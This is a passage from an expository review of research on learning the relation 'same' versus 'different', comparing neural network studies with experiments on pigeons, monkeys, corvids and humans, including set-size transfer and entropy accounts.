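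Other versions of the task took much more training. To imitate the infant study, Geiger and colleagues trained a recurrent network only on ABA sequences, with no examples of wrong patterns, and had it predict the list of numbers representing the next item rather than choose from a fixed vocabulary. It learned to continue the pattern with new items, but needed tens of thousands of training examples, counting repeats. The third task was to judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, meaning that the items were identical in both pairs or different in both. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. The researchers then took a network already trained on simple pairs and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It performed above chance with no further training and nearly perfectly within 2,000 examples. They had combined these three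 steps by hand, and they acknowledge that they cannot explain how an animal would come to do so.

These results refute the claim that ordinary networks cannot learn identity from examples, but they are weaker evidence about how easily networks learn it, because the main results come from the best settings found in a wide search. The new items were also new only in a limited sense, since they came from the same random process as the training items. In Marcus's terms they lay inside the training space, where he had always agreed that networks generalise. The dispute then depends on how new things are encoded in the learner's inputs. A photograph that a pigeon has never seen excites visual cells that have been active all its life, so Geiger and colleagues' codes seem the closer model, and inputs that were silent in training cannot alone explain why pigeons find "same" hard.

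Avoiding silent inputs may not be enough either. In *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018), standard networks still failed to learn general identity rules when every input unit had been active in training. The paper's explanation is that a standard network has no built-in link between a unit on the left and its counterpart on the right, so nothing favours comparing those two over any others. Geiger and colleagues object that such studies used only featural codes. Both points may be right, since a network that starts without the link can still learn it from enough varied examples.

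Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, kept the featural codes but rejected a different premise, that the weights for different items are independent. They made the network apply the same weights to every item, much as a convolutional network does to every part of an image. On a five-digit version of Marcus's copying task, an ordinary network got 12% of the new numbers right and the network with shared weights got 100%. On the infant patterns with new syllables, the ordinary network got 45%, which is about chance, and the network with shared weights again got 100%. The second network succeeds because its designers built in the assumption that all items should be handled alike, so the result shows that a network can hold a rule for "same" but not that it would learn one from examples.

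### What kind of training produces a rule

Marcus's problem also arises in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which represent each word or symbol, called a token, as a list of numbers. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on logic problems of the form "if A then B" while holding back 100 tokens. Marcus's weights had stayed at their starting values, but the lists for the unused tokens moved together until they were nearly identical. Training commonly includes a step that shrinks all the weights slightly. The researchers proved, for a standard training method, that this step shrinks the distance between any two unused tokens once the network fits its data well. If a network cannot tell two symbols apart, it cannot judge whether they are the same. The researchers restored transfer to the unused tokens by adding a mechanism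 for copying symbols from the input, training on more varied symbols, and either freezing the lists or resetting them periodically.

Li and Webb (2026) also found variety decisive in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. They trained transformers from scratch to complete a sequence after one example of an ABA or ABB pattern, then looked for an internal signal that stood for the pattern itself, whatever the tokens. They replaced the average internal state for one pattern with that for the other and counted how often the network's answer switched to match. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens the answer never switched, with 100 it switched 5% of the time, and with 500 or more it nearly always switched. The networks trained on 100 tokens had still learned to complete new sequences, so accuracy on an ordinary test did not show whether a network had such a signal.

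In a second comparison, Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role, then tested them with the roles reversed. With a vocabulary of 100, these networks were almost perfect on ordinary test items but failed on the reversed ones. Networks with larger vocabularies passed both tests. The results were much the same for transformers stripped of features that might favour rules, and for plain layered networks like those Geiger and colleagues used. Even with small vocabularies, the signal eventually appeared when training continued far beyond the point of high accuracy.

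Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found that the outcome also depends on how much training changes the network's hidden layer, which they call *richness*. They varied richness in a small network that judged whether two lists of random numbers were identical. When training changed the hidden layer a great deal, the network developed units that respond to the sum or the difference of the two items, much like the solution Geiger and colleagues wrote out. Their formula predicts about 97% accuracy on new items after training with only five different items, regardless of list length. When the hidden layer barely changed, the network in effect compared each new pair with its training pairs by a fixed measure of similarity, as an exemplar model does. It could still learn the task, but the number of training items it needed grew, at worst,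 with the square of the list length.

Tong and Pehlevan suggest that pigeons may be like the network whose hidden layer barely changes, and people like the one whose hidden layer changes a lot. They offer this as speculation because there is no settled way to measure richness in a living brain. If the comparison holds, a pigeon's accuracy on new items should rise slowly as the training set grows, and still be rising well beyond five pictures.

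## "Same" and "different" with two pictures

Most early experiments on "same" trained pigeons with only two or three colours, too few to show whether accuracy on new items rises as the training set grows. Researchers were asking the more basic question of whether the birds attend to the relation at all. In 1950 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had described matching-to-sample in pigeons as a set of simple chains, such as "red sample, then peck red". If a bird learns only such chains, it does not matter that the two reds match, and "red sample, then peck the triangle" would be no harder to learn.

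*Pigeons learn two matching tasks, two nonmatching tasks, or one of each* (Zentall, Peng and Mueller, 2022) reviews the experiments that followed. In 1961 Cumming and Berryman taught pigeons to match red, green and blue lights, then replaced blue with yellow. The birds did as well as before when the sample was red or green and yellow was the wrong option, but their accuracy fell to chance when yellow was both the sample and the right answer. This fits Skinner's description, since a bird with one chain for each trained colour has none for yellow.

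Thomas Zentall and his colleague Hogan offered another explanation. On the yellow trials the birds were choosing between a new colour and a familiar one, and pigeons avoid novelty. A bird that only avoided the new colour would have scored below chance, so some tendency to pick the match may have counteracted the avoidance.

In 1974 Zentall and Hogan ran a test in which both options were new. Some pigeons learned matching with red and green. Others learned *nonmatching*, in which the correct option differs from the sample. Every bird then moved on to yellow and blue. Half of each group kept its old task, and the other half switched to the opposite one. The birds that kept their task were more accurate on the new colours.

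The choice of colours undermined this result. Colombo and Scarf (2020) point out in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* that pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. A chain learned for red would therefore work for yellow too, without any grasp of sameness. In *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, Zentall (2021) accepts that resemblance between the colours may have played a part, but he finds a 1976 follow-up more convincing. In that study, he and Hogan trained the birds with a circle and a plus sign and then switched them to red and green, which resemble neither shape. The birds that kept their task again learned faster, though by a smaller margin.

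Colombo and Scarf are not persuaded by the follow-up either, because pigeons learn to match red and green quickly in any case. But all the birds in the second stage used red and green, so this cannot explain why one group learned faster than the other. The 1976 study is therefore some evidence that pigeons use the relation, but it is weak because the birds only learned the new problem sooner and did not solve it straight away.

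In 2018, Zentall and two co-workers published an experiment that used four colours and no new stimuli. In training, each sample always appeared with the same non-matching colour. In the test, the experimenters replaced one of the two options with a familiar colour that had never appeared with that sample. Birds trained on matching fell to chance when the experimenters replaced the matching colour, but stayed fairly accurate when they replaced the other one. Birds trained on nonmatching also fell to chance when the matching colour was replaced, although for them it was the wrong answer. They had apparently learned to find the match and avoid it, which a chain from the sample to the correct colour cannot explain.

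If pigeons use the relation, two problems that share it should be easier to learn together than two that don't. Zentall, Peng and Mueller taught 24 pigeons a red–green problem and a yellow–blue problem at the same time. Some birds had two matching problems, some had two nonmatching problems, and some had one of each. All three groups learned in about fifteen sessions of 80 trials, with no detectable difference in speed. With only two colours in each problem, sharing a relation gave no detectable advantage in learning, though the relation may still have affected the birds' later choices.

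### From two pictures to 152

In 1983 Anthony Wright and his colleagues reported on a same-different task with far more variety, built from 210 pictures. After nearly 20,000 trials, the pigeons were more than 80% correct on familiar pictures and 62% correct on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Colombo and Scarf warn that the birds in another early study may have learned the fixed order in which the left and right responses were correct.

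The clearest early success came in 1988, with matching-to-sample. Wright and his colleagues trained some pigeons on 152 pictures, each shown once a day, and others on two pictures. The first group was about 80% correct on new pictures, as accurate as on the trained ones. The second group did not transfer the skill to new pictures at all. Two pictures make only four different displays, because either one can be the sample and the match can be on the left or the right. A bird that keeps seeing the same four displays can simply learn where to peck for each.

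Wright later showed that pigeons could also transfer after training on only three cartoons, of an apple, a duck and some grapes. He varied how many times a bird had to peck the sample before the two options appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all did not transfer to new cartoons, while those that pecked it twenty times were as accurate on new cartoons as on the old ones. In his chapter in the online book *Avian Visual Cognition*, Wright describes birds that pecked ten times as a transition group, with moderate amounts of both kinds of learning.

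The design also showed what the unsuccessful birds had learned. Three cartoons make twelve displays, and Wright trained each bird on only six. A bird that had learned "if the sample is the duck, peck the duck" should have got the other six right, but the birds that pecked the sample once or not at all failed on them. They had memorised each display as a whole picture, which is even more specific than the chains Skinner had in mind.

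According to Colombo and Scarf, pecking has an effect because it separates the sample from the other pictures. If all three pictures appear together, nothing marks one of them as the picture to be matched, whereas twenty pecks at the sample while it is alone on the screen set it apart. Even with those pecks, another group of researchers found transfer only after training with three stimuli, not two. Monkeys have transferred after training with two stimuli and a single touch of the sample.

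These results make failures hard to interpret, because a pigeon that fails a transfer test may be unable to use the relation, or it may only have needed one more picture or ten more pecks.

### Doubling the set

In 2006 Jeffrey Katz and Wright therefore systematically varied the *set size*, the number of different items used to build the training trials. Goodman's thesis from Katz's laboratory, *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)* (2011), describes the procedure in detail.

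A trial began with one photograph on the screen, which the pigeon pecked twenty times. A second photograph then appeared below it, with a white rectangle to one side. Pecking the lower photograph earned grain if the two photographs were identical, and pecking the rectangle earned grain if they differed. After a mistake, the bird waited fifteen seconds and then repeated the trial until it chose correctly. Each session had 100 trials, half with identical pairs and half with different ones.

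Training began with eight pictures, which make 8 identical pairs and 56 different ones. Once a bird was accurate enough on these, it took a six-session transfer test. In each session, 90 trials used the training pictures and 10 used pictures the bird had never seen. Katz and Wright then doubled the training set repeatedly, retraining the birds each time, until it reached 1,024 pictures. They repeated the transfer test, with new pictures, at every set size except 16.

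| Set size | Identical pairs | Different pairs | Transfer to new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 56 | none |
| 16 | 16 | 240 | no test |
| 32 | 32 | 992 | none |
| 64 | 64 | 4,032 | partial |
| 128 | 128 | 16,256 | partial |
| 256 | 256 | 65,280 | full |
| 512 | 512 | 261,632 | full |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,047,552 | full |

*Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) reports that accuracy on new pictures rose from 50% to the level of the trained pictures, 80% to 85%. The first eight pictures took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn, and each later set took fewer.

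This slow improvement would be expected if pigeons resemble a network whose hidden layer barely changes in training, as Tong and Pehlevan speculated. To check whether it came from extra practice or familiarity with the tests, Katz and Wright trained two further groups on the original eight pictures throughout. One group took the transfer tests at the same points as the main group, and the other took a single test at the end. Neither transferred at all, so the improvement came from the added pictures.

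Memory alone cannot explain the results with the larger training sets, though it could explain good performance in training. With 256 pictures, if all pairs are equally likely, a given different pair appears about once in 1,300 sessions, so no bird could learn the different pairs one by one. A bird could still do very well in training by memorising the 256 identical pairs and pecking the white rectangle for everything else. On new pictures, however, it would always answer "different" and score exactly 50%. The pigeons scored 50% on new pictures after training on 8 pictures, but far above that after training on 256.

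### Three conditions for a transfer test

Katz, Wright and their co-workers hold that a transfer test should meet three conditions before anyone concludes that an animal has learned an abstract relation. First, the test stimuli must be new and look unlike the training stimuli, since otherwise the animal may be responding to resemblance. For the same reason, a test pair should not combine a new picture with an old one. Second, the experimenter must not repeat the test stimuli, because an animal that earns food for correct answers may learn those answers within a few trials. If there are too few stimuli to avoid repeats, only the first trial with each counts. Third, transfer must be full.

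Full transfer is the most demanding requirement, and many positive results with pigeons fall short of it. Suppose a bird is 90% correct on trained pairs and 70% on new ones. It might apply the relation on half of the new trials and guess on the rest, which gives 70% on average. Or it might never use the relation, and get 70% because some of the new pictures look like old ones. A group average of 70% is even harder to interpret, since half of the birds could score 90% and the other half 50%. The score alone cannot exclude any of these possibilities. The 62% of 1983 is ambiguous in this way, as are the scores of Katz and Wright's birds at 64 and 128 pictures.

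The results at 256 pictures and above meet all three conditions. Each new picture appeared in only one test trial, and the researchers chose test pictures that looked unlike the training ones. The claim of "full" transfer does depend on a failure to find a difference, and each bird had only sixty test trials at each set size, so a single bird's score could easily be ten points too high or too low by chance. But the conclusion is more secure than any one bird's score, because it is based on the average of several birds and the result was the same at three set sizes in a row.

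Such a strict standard also risks missing birds that use the relation, because pigeons' aversion to novelty can lower their scores. Full transfer is therefore good evidence that a bird has learned to use the relation, but anything less is inconclusive.

### The cost of starting small

Every bird in Katz and Wright's main group began with eight pictures. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009) started three new groups with 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures and then doubled each set in the same way. The 32-picture group learned its first set as quickly as the earlier birds had learned eight pictures, and it transferred better than those birds had when they reached 32. The groups that began with 64 and 1,024 pictures learned only somewhat more slowly and transferred fully from the start.

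A small first set therefore does long-lasting harm, but the conference abstract *Training with Different Initial Set Sizes and Same/Different Concept Learning in Pigeons* reports that the harm is not permanent. When the training set had reached 64 pictures, birds that had started with 64 transferred better than birds that had started with 32. By the end of training, all the groups were about 80% correct on new pictures.

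Wright's laboratory holds that pigeons trained on a few pictures do learn the relation, but only for those pictures, and that this narrow learning then hinders them when the set grows. The standard view is that an animal that fails to transfer has memorised the items. One way to tell the two accounts apart is to leave some pairs out of training and then test the bird on them, so that the pictures are old but the pairing is new. A bird that had learned the narrow relation would pass, while one that had memorised pairs would fail. Marcus found something similar in networks that learned to copy three digits but could not extend the copying to a fourth.

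Results from matching-to-sample suggest that the number of displays may matter more than the number of pictures. The abstract *Comparing Concept Learning in Matching-to-Sample and Same/Different by Pigeons* describes an experiment in which separate groups learned the two tasks with sets that doubled in size. The two transfer curves looked much alike when plotted against the number of different displays a bird could have seen. This may partly explain why three cartoons were enough for one task and eight photographs were not enough for the other, though it doesn't explain why the number of pecks matters so much.

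### Monkeys, nutcrackers and magpies

Rhesus and capuchin monkeys did the same task as the pigeons with the same pictures, making their choices by touching the screen. They learned the first eight pictures at about the same rate as the pigeons and, like them, did not transfer. Wright and Kelly report that the monkeys reached full transfer at 128 pictures and the pigeons at 256.

Clark's nutcrackers, relatives of the crow, did better than either at the start. These birds bury thousands of pine seeds and find them months later, so the researchers thought they might be especially good at keeping track of relations. After training on only eight pictures, they were 66% correct on new ones. According to *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2015), their accuracy on new pictures rose by about the same amount each time the training set doubled, and matched their accuracy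 on the training pictures once the set reached between 64 and 128 pictures.

Burying seeds probably doesn't explain the nutcrackers' success, because magpies depend much less on stored food and Wright and Kelly describe their results as virtually identical to the nutcrackers'. In *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept*, magpies reached full transfer at 128 pictures. Wright and Kelly conclude that skill with relations is built into the brains of these two species. This is a reasonable guess but hardly more, since both species belong to the same family.

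The gap between pigeons and monkeys may be smaller than it looks. Nakamura and colleagues found that pigeons that started with 32 or 64 pictures transferred as well as monkeys did at those set sizes. But the monkeys had started with only eight pictures, which may have held them back. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the two species would do equally well from the same start, and monkeys that began with 64 pictures might well do better still.

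### Whether resemblance explains the transfer

An exemplar model can transfer better when trained on larger sets without using the relation, so better transfer need not mean that a bird uses it. Zentall, Peng and Mueller see this problem in all the results from large sets. A flower in a test photograph, or a patch of the same colour, might remind the bird of a flower it saw in training.

In 2006, Wright and Katz tested whether the animals' transfer to new pictures depended on resemblance to the training pictures. If it did, accuracy should have been higher on the new pictures that people rated as more similar to the training ones. They found little or no correlation between accuracy and these ratings in any of the species. The evidence is useful but limited, because people's ratings are only a stand-in for what a pigeon sees. The researchers had also picked test pictures that looked unlike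 the training ones, so the ratings may all have been low, with too little variation to reveal even a real effect of resemblance.

Nakamura and colleagues' results are harder to explain by resemblance. Once the birds that had started with eight pictures reached a set of 32, a new photograph was about as likely to resemble one of their pictures as one used by the birds that had started with 32. Yet the birds that had started with 32 transferred better. Resemblance could still explain the difference if the eight-picture group's original pictures, which they had seen thousands of times, outweighed the others in memory. But this explanation goes beyond the simple claim that a larger set makes a lucky resemblance more likely.

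Full transfer is also hard for the resemblance account to explain. An old picture matches its stored copy perfectly, while a new one matches only in part, so a bird that relied on resemblance should do worse on new pictures. This argument is stronger with 256 pictures, where each identical pair returns about every five sessions, than with 1,024, where each returns only about once in twenty sessions and the bird may hardly remember it.

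The birds may have used some cue other than resemblance to old pictures or the relation between the two in front of them. The psychologist David Premack suggested that familiarity might be enough in tasks of this kind. A pigeon that has just pecked a picture twenty times might peck the lower picture if it looked like something it had just seen, and the rectangle if it did not. Mackintosh suggested that two pictures shown together might form a pattern with features of its own, as two identical photographs one above the other form a repeating design.

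The conference abstract *Same/Different Concept Learning* (2006) reports tests of both ideas. To weaken familiarity as a cue, the experimenters stopped requiring pecks at the first picture. To remove the combined pattern, they showed the first picture alone and then the second after a delay of up to thirty seconds. The pigeons transferred fully in both tests. Neither test excludes both cues, since familiarity is still available after the delay and the two pictures still appear side by side in the test without pecks. The birds could therefore have used a different cue in each test, but it seems more likely that they compared the pictures.

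### A difference in kind or in degree

Premack and Mackintosh both thought that species differ in kind, and that some can judge sameness while others, including pigeons, cannot. Mackintosh had some evidence for this from a 1985 study with Wilson and Boakes, in which members of the crow family transferred matching to new stimuli and pigeons did not.

Colombo and Scarf explain that Premack, by contrast, thought many animals could pick the option that matches a sample, because they respond to the matching object itself. He thought it was far harder for them to report a judgement using something unrelated to the objects, such as a red rectangle that stands for "different", and he believed that only chimpanzees with language training could do it. Monkeys without language training have since done so.

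Katz and Wright's task only partly meets Premack's requirement, because the white rectangle stands for "different" but the response for "same" is a peck at the lower picture. In his thesis, Goodman took four pigeons that had already shown full transfer and reversed the responses, so that the rectangle meant "same" and the lower picture meant "different". He then switched the meanings back and forth many times. The birds learned each reversal, and at the end they transferred fully to new pictures. Their answers therefore did not depend on a habit of pecking whatever matched, and they could report "same" by pecking a blank shape.

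Wright and Katz hold that the species differ only in degree. All of them do better on new pictures as the training set grows, and all eventually reach full transfer, though some need more examples. They also object to how earlier researchers interpreted failures. An experimenter who tests a species with only one set size and one number of pecks, and concludes that it lacks the ability, has assumed that the procedure suited the animal. The pigeon experiments support this objection, since changes as small as a third cartoon or nineteen extra pecks were enough for pigeons to succeed where they had failed.

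Colombo and Scarf share the view that species differ in degree, but they acknowledge a weakness in this reply. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that might be holding an animal back, so a believer in differences of degree can always attribute a failure to a condition that nobody has adjusted yet, and no failure can refute the view. The claim that pigeons lack the ability is easier to refute, because a single sound success would be enough, and the results with 256 pictures are such a success. On the evidence, the strong version of the difference in kind is wrong about pigeons. A weaker version, in which two species reach the same accuracy by different means, is still possible. Similar curves cannot rule it out, because a learner that stores examples and a learner that acquires a rule may both improve as examples accumulate.

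Colombo and Scarf add that honeybees trained to match in a Y-shaped maze transferred perfectly to new stimuli, and even from one sense to another. It would be odd for an insect to have a special faculty for judging sameness that pigeons lack. Martinho and Kacelnik reported an equally surprising result in 2016 with ducklings, which shortly after hatching learn to follow a moving object as if it were their mother. Each duckling watched a pair of moving objects, either identical or different, for 25 minutes. After half an hour in the dark, the ducklings could choose between two new pairs, and they preferred to follow the one with the same relation as the first.

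Wright and Kelly point out that the ducklings learned this in one session, while their own animals needed thousands of rewarded trials. The tasks differ, because a duckling only had to prefer one kind of pair, while a pigeon had to give a different response to each. Still, the ducklings had seen only one pair of objects. A bird's difficulty with "same" may therefore depend less on whether it can register the relation than on how many rewarded examples it needs before it responds to the relation instead of the particular pictures. Wright and Kelly suggest testing grown ducks on their pigeon task, to find out whether birds that learned "same" or "different" in their first days would learn it faster.

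## Same and different in displays of many items

Katz and Wright's pigeons judged two photographs at a time and needed hundreds of them before they transferred fully. A decade earlier, Wasserman's group had used few pictures but put many in each display. Wasserman, Hugart and Kirkpatrick-Steger (1995), in *Pigeons Show Same-Different Conceptualization After Training With Complex Visual Stimuli*, trained eight pigeons on arrays of sixteen small computer icons, arranged in four rows of four. The icons were all identical in "same" arrays and all different from one another in "different" arrays. The pigeons earned food by pecking one button for "same" arrays and another for "different" ones.

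Young and Wasserman's *Stimulus Control in Complex Visual Arrays* reports that, after about 13,000 trials, pigeons were right on 83% of the training arrays and 71% of arrays built from sixteen icons they had never seen. The same chapter describes pigeons that learned a two-item task with circles and plus signs to 87% accuracy but scored only 59% when colours replaced the shapes. Every icon in Wasserman's arrays appeared in both same and different displays, so no single icon indicated the correct answer. The buttons were also unrelated to the icons, as Premack required.

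Michael Young and Wasserman then improved the design in *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*. They scattered the sixteen icons at random over a grid of 25 positions, so that a bird could not rely on a few fixed layouts. Four pigeons reached 93% after 4,800 trials and scored 79% on new icons. In both experiments transfer was strong but partial, and accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower on new icons.

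### Measuring variety

An array of sixteen identical icons looks uniform and an array of sixteen different ones looks like a jumble. A pigeon might therefore sort them by how varied they look, without judging whether any two icons are the same. Young and Wasserman (1997), in *Entropy Detection by Pigeons*, proposed that this is what pigeons do, and they measured variety with *entropy*, a quantity from the mathematical theory of communication:

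H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is one kind of icon's share of the display, and the sum runs over all the kinds present. The unit is the bit, which is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities.

With sixteen identical icons there is only one kind, so *p* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0. With sixteen different icons, each kind has a share of 1/16, and log₂(1/16) is −4. Each kind therefore contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits, for a total of 4 bits. A display with eight copies of one icon and eight of another has two kinds with a share of ½ each, so its entropy is 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 bit. A display of just two different icons also has an entropy of 1 bit, because each icon's share is again ½.

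"Half and half" can also mean that eight icons are identical and the other eight all differ. The repeated icon then contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits and the eight single icons contribute 8 × 0.25 = 2 bits, for a total of 2.5 bits.

Young and Wasserman trained their pigeons only on the two extremes, 0 and 4 bits of entropy, and then tested them on mixtures in between. They built these mixtures in several ways so that entropy would not simply rise with the number of kinds of icon.

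| Sixteen-icon display | Kinds of icon | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 0 |
| 14 of one kind, 2 single icons | 3 | 0.67 |
| 13 of one kind, 3 single icons | 4 | 0.99 |
| 2 kinds, 8 copies each | 2 | 1 |
| 4 kinds, 4 copies each | 4 | 2 |
| 8 of one kind, 8 single icons | 9 | 2.5 |
| 8 kinds, 2 copies each | 8 | 3 |
| All different | 16 | 4 |

The pigeons pecked the "different" button more and more often as the variety of the display increased, with no sharp break. A learner that applied the rule "same means all identical" would instead answer "different" to every mixture. The displays with four kinds of icon are the most informative, because the number of kinds stays fixed while the entropy doubles. The pigeons answered "different" more often as the four kinds became more evenly balanced, so they could not have been relying on the number of kinds alone.

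*An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports three experiments with four birds each. Entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in the birds' choices across types of display, the number of kinds of icon for 70%, and the frequency of the most common icon for 60%. These comparisons leave out the training displays, which would have made every measure look better than it is.

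Entropy, however, only approximates what the pigeons respond to. It predicts the same answers to any two displays with equal entropy, such as two different icons and sixteen icons split evenly between two kinds. Castro, Wasserman and Young (2012), in *Variations on variability*, compared displays whose variety they had changed by mixing icons with displays where they had changed it by altering the number of icons. Entropy explained a large part of the results but not all of them. The formula also ignores degrees of resemblance, because it treats any two icons as either the same kind or not. A model that adds up the differences between neighbouring icons can take resemblance into account, and it fits the older data about as well as entropy does.

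A simpler possibility is that the birds responded to the visual texture that repetition creates, without attending to the individual icons. Young and Wasserman tested this by shifting every icon a small random distance, which made the same and different arrays nearly indistinguishable on a standard measure of regularity. The birds did just as well. In *Conclusions*, they add that rotating the icons to mixed orientations did not affect accuracy either.

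### Fewer items

The entropy account predicts that a pigeon trained to respond "same" to sixteen identical icons and "different" to sixteen different ones will respond "same" to a pair of different icons. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits however many there are, but the entropy of different icons falls with their number, from 4 bits for sixteen to 3 for eight, 2 for four and 1 for two. The pair's entropy of 1 bit is therefore closer to 0 than to 4.

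Young, Wasserman and Garner (1997), in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, trained pigeons on displays of sixteen icons and then tested them with fewer. The pigeons remained accurate on "same" displays of every size, but they called "different" displays "same" more often as the number of icons fell, and they consistently answered "same" to two different icons.

This result alone does not show that pigeons cannot judge two items. The birds had earned food only at 0 and 4 bits, so they would have earned just as much grain wherever they drew the boundary between "same" and "different" in that range. The second experiment is better evidence, because its birds trained from the outset on displays of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 icons and so could learn where the boundary lay. They still did worse with fewer icons, and again only on the "different" displays.

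The birds behaved differently when the icons came one at a time. In *Successive Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman describe pigeons that pecked through a list of sixteen icons and then reported whether the icons had all been the same or all different. Learning took about 35 days. The birds were 92% correct on the training lists but only 57% correct on lists of new icons. After they had learned a second set of icons, which took 11 days, they scored 73% on a new third set.

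When the experimenters shortened these lists, accuracy fell towards chance on both "same" and "different" lists. Entropy cannot explain the fall on "same" lists, because a list of identical icons has an entropy of 0 at any length. Lists of four icons in blocks (aaaabbbbccccdddd) also received fewer "different" answers than lists of the same four icons in rotation (abcdabcdabcdabcd), though both have an entropy of 2 bits.

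The birds may have been comparing each icon with the one before, a judgement about two items that would make the number of changes important. The block list ends in four identical icons, so the birds may instead have been judging the variety of only the last few they remembered. Young and Wasserman favoured the second kind of explanation. They found that icons late in the list had more influence than early ones, and that longer gaps between icons lowered accuracy. Their model accounted for 68% of the variation in the birds' choices with entropy alone, and for 89% once they added a fading memory and a process that gathers evidence as the list goes on.

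### Whether variety counts as "same"

Many researchers conclude that these pigeons detect variety without grasping the relation. Zhu, Hochmann and colleagues report how this argument applies to a harder task, matching one array to another. Animals succeed with sixteen-item arrays, typically fail with two-item ones, and do not transfer what they learn from the large arrays to the small ones. On this view, success reflects a perceptual property of the whole set, since an animal that had the concept "same" should be able to apply it to two items as well as to sixteen.

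Wasserman, Young and Castro (2021), in *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, reply that the concept is based on variety, and that baboons and human adults use variety too. Baboons learned the array task in less than a week, their accuracy fell only about ten points on new icons, and they gave graded answers to mixtures much as pigeons did.

Human results are harder for Wasserman's group to explain by entropy. When Young and Wasserman gave people the pigeons' task, 80% answered "different" to virtually every mixture, however little variety it had, and "same" almost only to arrays of identical icons. The other 20% gave graded answers. People used entropy more generally only when the experimenters trained them to tell arrays of about 1 bit from arrays of about 3 bits, so that they could no longer rely on whether all the icons were the same. People's ability to judge variety when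 the task leaves no alternative is weak evidence that their concept of sameness is based on it.

Display size also affects people, which is better support for the reply. Castro and Wasserman (2013), in *Humans deploy diverse strategies in learning same–different discrimination tasks*, had people learn by trial and error which of two responses went with each array, without mentioning sameness. Of those who saw two icons at a time, 52% never learned the task, compared with 21% of those who saw sixteen. Some people trained on pairs later answered "same" to any array that contained at least two identical icons. Castro, Young and Wasserman (2006), in *Effects of number of items and visual display variability on same-different discrimination*, also found that college students became faster and more accurate as the number of icons rose. Adults obviously have the concept of "same", so failure on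 two icons does not show that a learner lacks it.

People and pigeons also put the boundary between "same" and "different" in different places. A learner that responds to variety and sets its boundary just above 0 bits will give the same answers as one that checks whether all the items are identical. Most people behave like this, and pigeons do so less readily. Young and Wasserman found in *Detecting variety* that both species learn more easily to tell uniform displays from displays with any variety than to tell completely varied displays from displays with any repetition, though the advantage was smaller in pigeons.

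A display of only two items cannot be a mixture, and the two explanations cannot be told apart, because the entropy is 0 if the items are identical and 1 bit if they are not. Katz and Wright's birds could in principle have been detecting variety too. The smaller gap in entropy, 1 bit instead of 4, would help to explain why they needed so much training. But pigeons can also learn small differences in variety quickly if the display suits them. Robert Cook's group used arrays of several hundred elements in which a patch of odd elements stood out from a uniform background. The "different" displays had an entropy below 1 bit, yet the pigeons learned the task with little difficulty. Young and Wasserman suggest that Cook's birds had learned to look for something odd, while their own had learned to judge variety.

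The two sides of the dispute agree on more than their wording suggests. Variety depends on how the items in a display relate to one another, so a category defined by variety is relational, and the pigeons' transfer to new icons is evidence that they can learn such a category. However, their graded answers to mixtures show that this category is different from "identical". A bird that calls thirteen matching icons and three odd ones "same" more often than it calls sixteen different ones "same" is treating sameness as a quantity.

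### Comparing one display with another

In the Iowa experiments, pigeons could answer from a single display or list. In *Difficulties in the Learning of Same-Different Discrimination Using Multiple-Item Displays in Pigeons*, Shimada, Ohkita and colleagues (2026) instead showed four pigeons one display of eight items and then another, and the birds had to report whether the two matched. Each bird had between 12,288 and 13,120 trials, about as many as Wasserman's first group had needed to reach 83% correct, but only one of the four got as far as the test.

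Young and Wasserman report that pigeons can learn to judge whether the items in a display are all alike when there are eight or more of them, so the number of items can't be what makes the sixteen-icon task easy. It is probably easy because the bird can see the answer in the variety of the display. A pigeon in the Japanese experiment had to remember the first display and compare the second with it, and a varied second display could equally well match or not.

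Shimada and colleagues think attention and memory may be key to how pigeons come to judge sameness. Memory for single icons does not seem to be the obstacle, since the Iowa birds coped with lists of sixteen. Remembering eight items at once may be much harder, and a bird that attends to only some of them will miss a change among the rest. With four birds, one of which succeeded, the experiment cannot show whether the others failed to remember the first display or failed to compare the two.

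## Symmetry and insideness

A pigeon judging symmetry doesn't have to remember anything, because the two things it must compare are halves of one pattern. A pattern is *bilaterally symmetrical* if one half mirrors the other across a line, the axis. The smallest case is two cells side by side, each black or white. Of the four possible patterns, only black–black and white–white are symmetrical. The four patterns have the same form as the cat-and-car pairs, so a learner that only adds up evidence from each cell cannot tell which are symmetrical.

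Larger patterns offer a way round this. Where a shape touches the axis of a symmetrical pattern, it joins its mirror image to form a bar that extends equally far left and right. A learner that looks only for such bars along the middle may classify most patterns correctly without comparing their outer parts. It can therefore score well on new patterns without having learned the relation of symmetry.

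### The dispute over symmetry

Delius and Habers reported in *Symmetry* (1978) that pigeons could learn symmetry, which another group had tried and failed to teach. Their birds faced two keys, one showing a symmetrical white figure and the other an asymmetrical one. Some birds earned grain for pecking the symmetrical figure and others for pecking the asymmetrical one. The experimenters introduced 30 figures over 140 daily sessions of 40 trials, slowly at first and then faster.

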